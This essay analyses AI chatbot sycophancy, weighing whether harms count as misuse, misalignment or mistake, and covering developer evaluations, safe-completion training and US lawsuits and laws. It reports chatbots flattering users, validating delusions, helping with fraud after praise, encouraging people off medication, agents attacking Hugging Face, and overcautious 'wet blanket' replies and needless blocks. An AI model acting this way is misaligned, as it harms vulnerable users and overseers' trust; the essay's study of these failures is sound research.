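The allegations in James Gates's suit come closest to sycophantic compliance. Gates, from North Carolina, says his wife consulted ChatGPT about their marriage. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that it took her side for months, fuelling her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

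The evidence for that account is thin so far. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. The husband she was complaining about is the one who described her beliefs as delusions. Even if the chat logs contain such a plan, they won't by themselves show that ChatGPT wrote it out of sympathy for her. The model might have given the same plan to a stranger who asked once, perhaps under the pretext of writing a crime novel. To find out, someone would have to put her final request to the same version of ChatGPT twice, once with the conversations about her marriage and once without them.

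## Which category do these harms belong to?

The cases of the man with the payroll email, Michael Lines and Adam Raine have little in common except that a chatbot may have been too ready to please, so one label is unlikely to suit all three. They could be classed as misuse, misalignment, mistake, none of these, or both misuse and misalignment. There is a decent argument for each option, but each also has problems.

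### The argument for misuse

The man with the payroll email chose the victim, the method and the purpose. He used flattery to get the chatbot's help, and the chatbot had no plan of its own to rob anyone. This is misuse, even though the chatbot may need better training, just as it is still burglary when a burglar charms a receptionist into lending him the keys.

Shah and colleagues' measures against misuse fit this reading. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around refusals. Telling a chatbot that a good assistant would trust you is arguably a crude jailbreak. On this view, sycophancy is one of many weaknesses an attacker can exploit and doesn't need separate treatment.

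But the man wanted the same money whether or not he added the remark about trust, so his intention can't explain why the chatbot declined one version of the request and granted the other. The explanation has to include something about the chatbot.

Misuse also requires a user who means harm. In Shah and colleagues' summary, the user instructs the system to take harmful actions. Their fuller definition covers any intentional use of the system to cause harm, including modifying or deploying it. Lines did neither when he told GPT-4o he was afraid that he was deluded.

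Read literally, the definition also covers a suicidal user. But Shah and colleagues call it similar to an older definition of "malicious use", in which someone aims to undermine the security of "another individual, organization or collective". The older definition excludes a suicidal user because he isn't attacking anyone else.

### The argument for misalignment

GPT-4o's flattery violated OpenAI's published rules, didn't require any user to intend harm, and apparently came from training. This argument can therefore apply to Lines as well as the fraudster.

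Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, and sycophancy could come from either. One is specification gaming, for example when raters reward flattery and the model learns to flatter. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

Training could produce a model the developer didn't want even if the reward signal was right about every example and no rater ever rewarded help with a crime. In ordinary conversations, the answer that pleases the user is usually also the one that is useful to him, so a model could learn either goal and score equally well. The difference would appear only when someone like the man with the email asked for something that would please him and hurt somebody else.

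One difficulty for this argument is that developers want chatbots to adapt to people, for example by using simpler words with a child or remembering that someone is vegetarian. Batzner and colleagues point out that it's unclear how sycophancy differs from this sort of personalisation. If sycophancy is the same adaptability carried too far, developers object to some of the disposition's results rather than to the disposition itself.

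One reply is that a chatbot should adapt its manner but not its judgement. A doctor may break bad news more gently to a nervous patient but shouldn't change the diagnosis. Manner and judgement may be hard to separate inside a model, since Ibrahim and colleagues trained models only to sound warmer and found that they also made more factual errors. Still, Shah and colleagues' definition concerns the reasons behind harmful outputs, so it's enough that the developer wouldn't accept "he wanted to hear it" as a reason for telling a man that he isn't ill, even if the developer accepts adaptability in general.

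### The argument for mistake

A chatbot has only the text it is given, so it can't see that a user hasn't slept for four days or that his sister is crying in the next room. Some replies that look terrible in a lawsuit would be harmless to most people who sent the same message, and a model can't always tell which users they would harm.

Mistakes can also come from a lack of ability. Shah and colleagues give the present-day example of an AI system that missed the sarcasm in a suggestion to add glue to pizza and took it as serious advice. Similarly, a chatbot might treat a man's excitement about the number 47 as the start of a puzzle, where a psychiatrist would suspect a symptom. The remedy would then be to make the model more capable rather than less agreeable.

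However, Shah and colleagues limit the category in ways that exclude most of the cases here. The user must not have requested or intended the harm, which rules out the fraud and, read literally, requests for help with self-harm. The harm must also come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, during which the wider circumstances stay roughly the same. Lines's chats about being the son of man went on for weeks. A single reply can be a slip, but it's hard to describe weeks of replies that way, especially when the user supplies the missing fact himself, as Lines did when he said he might be deluded.

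A model might even lack information about a user because it is sycophantic. If a patient claims to have discovered a law of physics, a doctor will probably ask how he has been sleeping. If raters give chatbots lower scores for asking such questions, training would teach a model not to ask them, and it would not get the information it needed. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by counting how often more and less sycophantic versions of a model ask a question before they answer.

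The pizza example also blurs the boundary between mistake and misalignment, because the failure to recognise a joke comes from the model too. The best way to separate them is probably to find out what caused the reply. If the reply depended on an internal signal that the user wanted agreement, the cause is intrinsic in Shah and colleagues' sense, even if the model never detected the danger. "Mistake" is the better word if that signal made no difference and the model just failed to detect the danger.

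### Is there an adversary at all?

In Shah and colleagues' overview diagram, misuse involves a hostile user and misalignment a hostile AI. Lines wanted reassurance, and GPT-4o continued a story that had built up between them. It's hard to see either as hostile, which is a reason to think neither label fits.

Researchers can classify such failures without deciding who meant harm. Li and colleagues sort sycophantic replies by what the model goes along with, how the reply shifts towards the user, and how serious the consequences are. The model may go along with a false factual claim, a belief or judgement, or an emotional state. Their scheme therefore separates a chatbot that accepts the wrong date for a battle from one that accepts a man's belief that he is Jesus, though both could be misaligned in Shah and colleagues' terms. The scheme is less useful for the payroll email, where the chatbot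 went along with a request.

"Neither" is most convincing for harms that build up slowly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a risk of AI companions, which people use for friendship or comfort. It calls this risk *emotional overreliance*, meaning reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Most current safety tests check whether a model rejects harmful requests. But replies that repeatedly encourage someone to withdraw from other people may strengthen overreliance, and a test that looks at one reply at a time can miss the pattern. For example, it may be kind for a chatbot to tell a lonely man once that it will always be there for him, but if it tells him every night for a year, he may stop phoning his brother.

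Shah and colleagues might call this a structural risk, since their examples include AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. But they count a harm as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. Delusions validated by a chatbot don't seem to meet that condition. GPT-4o declined to speak as God for Lines after OpenAI updated its handling of distress, so changes to a single system were apparently enough, at least on that occasion.

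The objection may be right about slow dependence, but it doesn't exclude the delusion cases from misalignment. The definition of misalignment doesn't require an adversary, although the diagram does.

### Can it be both?

Filan suggested to Albanie that, on one of the paper's wordings, misuse could also be misalignment. Albanie said this was a good point and that the areas were mainly useful for organising remedies. The same harm can involve both misuse and misalignment, just as a car crash can result from both a drunk driver and bad brakes.

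This overlap extends far beyond sycophancy. Suppose a developer trains a model so poorly to refuse fraud that it writes phishing emails for anyone who asks. The harmful output is caused by the model's training, in a way its designers wouldn't endorse, so it meets Shah and colleagues' precise definition of misalignment even though eagerness to please plays no part. By the same reasoning, much successful misuse would also be misalignment. Calling the payroll email "both" might then be true without telling us anything about the compliment.

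Just before raising the overlap, Filan had described misalignment more narrowly, as a model doing something it knows is bad "but not because someone else got it to do the bad thing". Albanie called this a good summary, apart from slight nuances. The added condition would make the payroll email plain misuse, but it isn't part of the paper's definition. It would also mean, oddly, that a model could drop its safeguards for everyone who complimented it and never count as misaligned, because someone would always have asked.

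It seems better to accept that misuse and misalignment can overlap, but to count a case of sycophantic compliance as both only when the model's tendency to please the user changed the outcome.

### Two counterfactual tests

Two comparisons can help to show whether a harm belongs to misuse, misalignment or both. In the *innocent-user test*, we keep the model the same and imagine a user who meant no harm. If the harm disappears, it depended on the user's intention, which points towards misuse. In the *independent-model test*, we keep the user the same and imagine a model less disposed to please. If the harm disappears, it depended on that disposition, which points towards misalignment.

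Both labels apply if either change would have prevented the harm. If neither would have, the harm has another explanation, such as a missing fact or a gap in refusal training.

The innocent-user test applies to harm rather than output. GPT-4o's affirmations celebrating hunger could have endangered a real patient, but the person who asked for them was only pretending to be ill.

We also have to set aside backup causes and consider only the harm done through the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot had refused, the man might have written the payroll email himself, and his colleague would have lost her money anyway. Backup causes can also exist inside the model. If a chatbot is both eager to please and badly trained to refuse fraud, making it more independent might not stop it from writing the email, even though its eagerness alone would have been enough to produce it.

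The table applies both tests to four cases in which the chatbot did what the user wanted.

| Case | Would the harm occur with the same model and an innocent user? | Would it occur with the same user and a more independent model? | Category favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for help with fraud | No | Usually yes | Misuse |
| Same request with praise or disappointment | No | **Open**, with some evidence for no | Misuse, possibly with misalignment |
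| Validated delusion | Yes, because the user already meant no harm | **Open**: less validation is likely, but the effect on the illness is unknown | Misalignment, or mistake if the conversation gave no sign of illness |
| Request for help with self-harm | No, though the chatbot may have shaped the intention | **Open** | **Open** |

The answer "usually yes" for plain requests is based on Wang and colleagues' finding that making their largest model far less sycophantic barely changed how often it refused such requests. If this carries over to the chatbots people use, sycophancy explains little of why they comply with plain requests for harmful help.

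Under pressure, the more sycophantic version of the model complied with dozens of harmful requests that the less sycophantic version still refused. That would make some of these cases both misuse and misalignment, but the classification remains unsettled because the experiment didn't separate approval-seeking from obedience.

When a chatbot validates a delusion, the innocent-user test doesn't require imagining a different user, because the real user meant no harm. That rules out misuse. It's harder to say what a more independent model would have changed. GPT-5.4 joined in delusions much less often than GPT-4o in Moore and colleagues' test, but the two models differ in many ways besides sycophancy. Even a large drop in validation wouldn't show that the user would have stayed well. A less agreeable chatbot might have spared Lines some of the harm without preventing his illness.

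The innocent-user test works poorly for self-harm. The user's intention matters, since a novelist who asked the same question as a suicidal teenager might come to no harm. But if the chatbot helped form the teenager's intention, we can't change only what he wanted while holding the model's behaviour fixed. Someone with access to Adam Raine's sealed conversations and a less sycophantic version of the same model could, in principle, run the independent-model test.

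### Which of a company's choices shows its intent?

Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes by what the developer intended. That intention is easy to identify for the payroll email, since no ordinary AI company wants its chatbot to steal passwords. It is harder to identify for sycophancy, because OpenAI's rules forbade sycophancy while its training rewarded answers that users liked, and either the rules or the training could reflect the company's real intention.

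The published rules are a good standard for judging misalignment, because companies write them to say how a model should behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a document as a blueprint that guides a model's development, training and evaluation, and lists it separately from an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for users. The two are easily confused in arguments about blame. In the Raine case, OpenAI cited its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, which is a rule for users and so is relevant to misuse. OpenAI also instructs the model not to be sycophantic, and a breach of that instruction is relevant to misalignment.

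Treating the reward as the intention also creates a logical problem. If a company by definition intended whatever it rewarded, specification gaming couldn't happen, and a model that pursued approval regardless of the consequences would be perfectly aligned.

A company can also sincerely want one thing and reward another because it's easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to promote users' wellbeing means dealing with the difference between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. A thumbs-up mostly records what they want in the moment.

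But publishing rules is easy. A delivery firm might tell its drivers to obey the speed limit and then pay them by the parcel. If the drivers sped for years and the firm never changed how it paid them, people would stop believing that it meant the rule. If published rules always determined what a company intended, a company could profit indefinitely from a trait in its model and describe each resulting harm as a departure from its intentions.

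Shah and colleagues' precise definition concerns reasons that the designers "would not endorse", so a better approach is to look at how the designers react when they learn what the model is doing and why. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update is good evidence that the company didn't endorse that degree of flattery. But the March version it restored was reportedly sycophantic too, and to the extent that OpenAI knew this, it was tolerating it.

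A company can tolerate a harm without intending it, just as a brewery knows that some of its customers will drive home drunk but doesn't want them to. In such cases, Shah and colleagues' two definitions of misalignment can lead to different conclusions. Under the short definition, a misaligned model knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. OpenAI presumably never wanted anyone to lose touch with reality, so the March version could still qualify. Under the precise definition, the designers must reject the *reason* for the harm. A company that accepted approval-seeking because it kept customers coming back might regret the harm but endorse the reason, so its model might not count as misaligned.

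Suppose such a company's chatbot validated a user's delusion, and the company had known this was likely. This wouldn't be misuse, because the user meant no harm, or misalignment under the precise definition. It would also be odd to call it a mistake, because the relevant facts were in the conversation. The harm would fall outside all three areas, even though the developer would be more to blame than one that had never noticed the problem. This gap is understandable, because Shah and colleagues were writing about a developer that is trying to avoid harm, but it means that "misaligned" doesn't measure how much a company is to blame.

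It can also be unclear whose endorsement counts. For example, OpenAI's Model Behavior team reportedly had doubts about the April model, but the company launched it anyway.

"Misalignment" seems the right word for the April update, because the published rule and OpenAI's reaction both support it. The label is less certain for the sycophancy that remained, because it depends on what OpenAI knew about that sycophancy and whether training continued to reward it.

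### Is examining the model enough?

Shah and colleagues claim that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs". This claim needs qualifying if misalignment depends on what designers would endorse.

The claim works quite well for the payroll email. A researcher could compare the two versions of the request and look inside the model for the cause without knowing anything about the man.

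But a researcher who finds the cause still has to decide whether it's a fault. Suppose two companies use identical models, one to sell a fantasy game in which players expect characters to call them the chosen one, and the other to sell a health adviser. When a user claims to be a prophet, both chatbots agree for the same internal reason. The game's designers might endorse that reason while the health company's wouldn't, and a researcher couldn't learn this by examining the model.

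Shah and colleagues' own approach to finding misalignment, which they call *informed oversight*, involves this kind of judgement. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the model "knew" when it produced an output, including any heuristics that training had built in, and if they always correctly endorsed the output. Examining the model could in principle supply that knowledge, but people have to decide whether to endorse the output, and for that they need a view of what the product is for.

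The condition "for specific inputs" also matters, because ChatGPT's input can include a system prompt, stored memories and a long conversation as well as the latest message. A researcher with a copy of GPT-4o would also need OpenAI's logs to find out whether the input included Lines's diagnosis, and would then already be studying how the company had deployed the model.

Someone also has to choose which inputs to examine, and OpenAI's fixed test prompts missed the flattery in the April update. Shah and colleagues themselves say that a model's goals may generalise differently depending on the deployment context, and that some contexts may bring out undesirable goals. Examining the model may be enough for a given input, but we may need to watch how people use it to find out which inputs matter.

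Harms spread over many conversations are harder still. If, in 200 separate chats, a chatbot without memory discourages a man from seeing his friends, no single input contains the whole pattern. For this reason, *From Reliance to Overreliance* argues for evaluating patterns of interaction across conversations. A researcher could still examine the model's tendency in each chat, but could easily underestimate the danger without knowing that all the chats were with the same person.

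Shah and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable when the task is to find the cause of one output, given the full input and a clear idea of what the designers want. It's a poor guide to deciding whether a chatbot used by millions of people is too sycophantic.

### Malicious use and malfunctions

Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report 2026* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society. A summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as cases where AI systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters".

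That description of malicious use doesn't mention the developer. If a criminal gang built a chatbot to write phishing emails and used it to rob people, this would be malicious use as Inside Privacy describes it. It wouldn't be misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, because the gang is the developer and wanted the harm. The two schemes agree on the payroll email, since the man meant to cause harm and the developer didn't want him to.

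Bengio and colleagues discuss sycophancy in a section on influence and manipulation, which comes under malicious use. The section covers criminals who use AI-generated content to trick people into sending money. It also covers products optimised for user engagement, which studies have found can foster dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. Sycophancy might also seem to belong with malfunctions, where the executive summary lists misleading advice as a reliability problem.

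Bengio and colleagues describe effects of this second kind as unintended and refer readers to their section on human autonomy, under systemic risks. They explain that their section on manipulation is mainly about misuse but that much of its evidence also applies to other risks. This is a sensible way to organise a chapter, because a study of how chatbots change people's minds is relevant whether or not anyone planned the change. But it places harms without a malicious user under the heading of malicious use.

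They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, which also fits flattery awkwardly. A scammer has an obvious goal, but a chatbot's flattery might serve the company's wish to keep a customer, or it might have no goal and just be a habit that training reinforced. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and a developer could train a model this way without planning to manipulate anyone.

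Calling sycophancy a malfunction wouldn't avoid the problem of intent either, because under Inside Privacy's wording someone still has to decide what the "intended parameters" were. If a company knowingly rewarded its chatbot for telling people what they wanted to hear, a chatbot that did so might be working as intended.

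## What does the classification change in practice?

A developer that treats a harmful conversation as misuse will mostly look for ways to stop the user, while one that treats it as misalignment will mostly look for ways to change the model. Large developers do some of both, but the label still affects which failures they test for and which can delay a launch. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was flawed because it flattered users, but most of the tests that could have blocked it concerned malicious users.

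### What each set of remedies misses

The remedies for misuse are refusal training, classifiers (separate programs that scan messages or replies for prohibited content), monitoring and account bans. They should work fairly well against the man with the payroll email. A classifier that checks only the finished email gives the same result whether or not he complimented the chatbot first. If he keeps trying, the developer can close his account.

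Michael Lines wanted to know whether he was deluded, and he needed a chatbot that would disagree with him. A developer could build a classifier for religious delusions, but using it to refuse him a reply or suspend his account would have done little to help him.

The remedies for misalignment suit his case better. A developer can give user approval less weight in training, or penalise sycophantic answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. It can also audit the model with simulated users who have bad plans or odd beliefs but no wish to hurt anyone. These measures probably wouldn't stop much ordinary fraud, because Wang and colleagues found that making a model less sycophantic barely changed how often it refused plain requests. A less agreeable chatbot could still be fooled by the story about a security drill.

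The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of case.

| Case | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans | New rewards, sycophancy tests and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for help with fraud | Should help | Probably little effect |
| Same request with praise or disappointment | Should help | May help |
| Validated delusion | Little effect | Should reduce validation, with an unknown effect on the illness |
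| Suicidal user who asks about methods | Can withhold the information, but a ban may isolate the user | May stop the chatbot from endorsing the plan |
| Victim who reports a dangerous user | Helps if staff act on the report | No effect |

Monitoring is useful for more than catching misuse. The Raine and Doe complaints allege that OpenAI had warnings and did too little about them. If a company builds its monitoring to catch criminals, the natural response to a flag is to suspend the account, and the company may have no plan for a teenager who needs to talk to a person.

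### Where developers test for it

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), treated cooperation with misuse as a question about the model's alignment. An automated auditor played users who wanted help with crimes such as making drugs or planning attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help them than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 or Anthropic's Claude models.

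The models ranked differently on sycophancy. Every model except o3 showed some, and validation of simulated users' delusions was most noticeable in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 was therefore comparatively good at resisting criminal requests but comparatively bad at resisting delusions, which is further evidence that a model can be good at one without being good at the other. However, the users were simulated and the companies had relaxed some of the usual external safeguards, so the results don't show how the products would have behaved.

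Anthropic still treats cooperation with misuse as part of alignment. In the alignment assessment of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The model also more readily accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation, such as the false story about a security drill. Although the user is lying, how readily a model accepts the lie is a trait of the model, so it makes sense to measure it.

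The card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, puts sycophancy in the same assessment. Anthropic found markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and better resistance to misuse. Neither change necessarily caused the other. Hallucination also fell, so better training in general could explain both.

Anthropic reports its tests of responses to distress in a different part of its cards, on safeguards and harmlessness. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how the models responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely fixed these and some child-safety problems. Changing the prompt is a quick and reasonable fix, but other companies that build products on the same models write their own system prompts and wouldn't automatically benefit. Anthropic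 reported that the later Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and child safety.

Under this division, tests could miss replies that are both sycophantic and a bad response to distress, such as a chatbot telling a suicidal user that his plan sounds peaceful. A sycophancy test built around business plans would miss that reply, as would a self-harm test that only checks for a helpline number. Anthropic has since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026.

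OpenAI divides its tests somewhat differently. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, has separate sections for safe completions (explained below), jailbreaks, mental health and alignment. One of the mental-health tests uses simulated adversarial users. The sections listed after the alignment heading cover, for example, whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users. So OpenAI treats a reply to someone with a delusion mainly as a mental-health question, and uses "alignment" mostly for cases where a model oversteps its instructions or hides what it did.

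The mental-health tests fill a gap OpenAI had acknowledged. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus and would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage that distinguishes "malicious misuse by human actors" from "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior". Neither category obviously covers a chatbot that flatters a well-meaning user, because nobody is being malicious and the model's behaviour doesn't look unauthorised.

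Which heading a company uses for sycophancy probably matters less than whether a bad result can stop a launch. A sycophancy score used only to track progress gives users little protection, even if the company lists it under alignment.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Ordinary refusal training makes a model's response depend heavily on the user's apparent purpose, so a dishonest user has a reason to disguise their real purpose. It also works badly for *dual-use* questions, where the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose. A question about igniting fireworks might come from someone running a display or someone building a bomb.

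With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced *safe completions*, which trains a model by judging its answers. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that the training scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores to get the reward. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining why the model won't do it and suggesting a safer alternative.

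Suppose the man who wants to secretly stop taking his blood-pressure tablets makes his request to a model undergoing this kind of training. These scores are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete schedule for stopping | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Explains the danger and offers questions for his doctor | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

In the earlier example, the developer added the user's approval to the other scores, so enough approval could make up for a dangerous answer. If the scores are multiplied instead, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total score of zero, however much the user would like it. The bare refusal also scores poorly, so training also pushes the model to offer something useful.

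OpenAI's researchers reported that models trained this way were safer than refusal-trained models, especially on dual-use questions, and considerably more helpful. Their unsafe mistakes also tended to be less serious. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own method with its own graders.

The approach is attractive for the payroll email because the email would be just as dangerous if the man had been rude. If training made the model attend only to what it was about to write, praise and cover stories would stop working. But wording still matters in practice. According to the card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI had to adjust the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks.

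The method also depends on what the safety grader counts as unsafe. A grader that checks for prohibited content might give "I am so proud of you" a full safety score. The result would then depend on the helpfulness score, and a grader could easily score warm encouragement as help. To catch responses that validate a delusion, a developer would have to give the grader the user's messages and instruct it to treat such validation as unsafe.

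Some outputs, such as the reports about Jane Doe, are dangerous largely because of what the user does with them, and no score based on the text alone can reflect that.

### The cost of overcorrecting

A chatbot can also become too quick to disagree. Anthropic found that as Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic, it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for responses that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A user who says she is furious with her sister may only want sympathy, and a lecture about hearing both sides would be unkind and probably useless.

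Coldness is also a safety problem for people in distress. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a stiff refusal may not go on to confide in a person. A model can take someone's pain seriously without endorsing their plan, but one that has learned to avoid anything resembling validation might withhold sympathy as well as agreement.

Needless refusals are a problem too. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 rarely refused benign prompts about matters such as user wellbeing. Technical users seem to have had more trouble. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor. The earlier version therefore probably stopped a fair amount of legitimate work, though the percentage doesn't show how common the blocks were.

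Developers can guard against this by testing for both errors. A test of only bad plans would give a perfect score to a chatbot that discourages everything. Each bad plan therefore needs a matching good one, such as the plan of a woman who wants to leave her job to trade shares and has years of experience and ample savings. The chatbot passes only if it warns the woman with the bad plan and doesn't discourage the woman with the good one.

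### The states' suits

Courts and legislatures don't have to use the researchers' categories. So far, American officials have mostly treated these harms as matters of consumer protection and product design.

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies seeking stronger safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter makes it harder for any of these companies to claim later that they weren't warned.

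Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they use the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't.

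The states use sycophancy as part of their evidence for a wider claim of manipulation. They argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains that friendliness matters to the case because a reassuring chatbot earns trust, which gives its advice more influence over a vulnerable person. The manipulation claim doesn't require that the user meant harm or that the model had any knowledge, so a court could decide that OpenAI misled its customers without choosing between misuse and misalignment.

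The same complaints cover AI agents that committed computer crimes without anyone asking them to. So the states are suing over flattery and agents acting on their own in one lawsuit, as two dangers of a product that its maker called safe.

TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, though the states doubt that the current version is less dangerous.

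Oregon brought its own suit on 17 November, asking for at least $2 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" features to hook users, including "sycophantic responses". Calling the behaviour misalignment implies nearly the opposite, that it was a fault the company was trying to avoid, so a company in this position has an obvious reason to prefer that word.

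OpenAI uses the word "misaligned" about its agents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, describing the company as a public nuisance. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and had worked to address "misaligned model activity", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

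The suits are at an early stage. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The eight states' claims were still allegations on 4 December (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

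### Medical advice without a licence

Another approach is to ask whether the chatbot did something that only a licensed professional may do. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco partly on this basis. According to his complaint, as described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he started using ChatGPT in June 2025 to help him write poetry and soon relied on it for medical advice.

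When he told ChatGPT that he wouldn't take a mood stabiliser his doctor had prescribed, it allegedly replied that he had "every right" to stop and offered to help him come off it. His lawyers blame its "repeated encouragement and constant praise" for a crisis that put him in a psychiatric hospital, though they acknowledge that it sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. Even if their account is right, nobody has shown that a less flattering model would have responded differently.

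The licensing claim doesn't depend on showing that the chatbot flattered the user. California bars people from practising medicine without a licence, and a chatbot's dosing schedule might break that rule even without flattery. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports on a suit filed on 27 October, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. The report doesn't mention flattery, and a plain request and a gap in refusal training would be enough to explain the schedule.

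OpenAI responds to such claims by saying that people shouldn't use ChatGPT this way. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* quotes a spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The company says much the same in its terms. This is again misuse in the product-liability sense, and the position is somewhat awkward for a company whose ChatGPT Health feature lets people connect their medical records.

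Licensing rules are a limited response to sycophancy. Telling a man that he is a prophet isn't medical advice, at least on its face. A strict rule could also stop chatbots from giving useful information to the more than 40 million Americans who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health every day. No court appears to have ruled yet on the claims in Rosenthal's suit or the parents'.

### California's companion-chatbot law

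California has gone further and regulated flattery directly, though only for children. Its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026), the law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social or emotional needs and excludes most customer-service tools. Operators must disclose certain facts to users and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and they have extra duties when they know a user is a minor.

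On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces those extra duties with a much longer set. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), even though the company is fighting Raine's parents in court.

According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context". They must also try to stop it from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature described the excessive praise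 or flattery as "overly sycophantic responses".

The final wording is easier to apply but narrower. The rule on flattery wouldn't obviously cover a chatbot that calmly agrees that secret signals are real without praising anyone. Some of the other requirements might still help. By default, operators must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and must switch off memory that lasts between conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Moore and colleagues found that models behaved worse as conversations grew longer, so a time limit could reduce the harm even if nobody works out why that happens.

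Operators must assess the risks to children and document how they will reduce them before releasing or substantially changing a companion chatbot. Independent audits follow, with the first due by 2029 for existing products. The April 2025 update might have counted as a substantial change. If so, a rule like this would have required OpenAI to look for risks that its launch tests missed. But an assessment only helps if the company thinks to include sycophancy in it.

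The law protects adults much less. Lines and John Jacquez were both in their thirties, so the new rules would have covered them only if OpenAI had chosen to apply its child protections to everyone, which the law allows instead of checking ages. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its requirements start on 1 July.

The company's intent still affects the penalty. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. For 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million for negligent violations and $150 million for intentional ones. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over some violations, including a failure to take reasonable measures against flattery. They don't have to show that the company wanted to flatter them.
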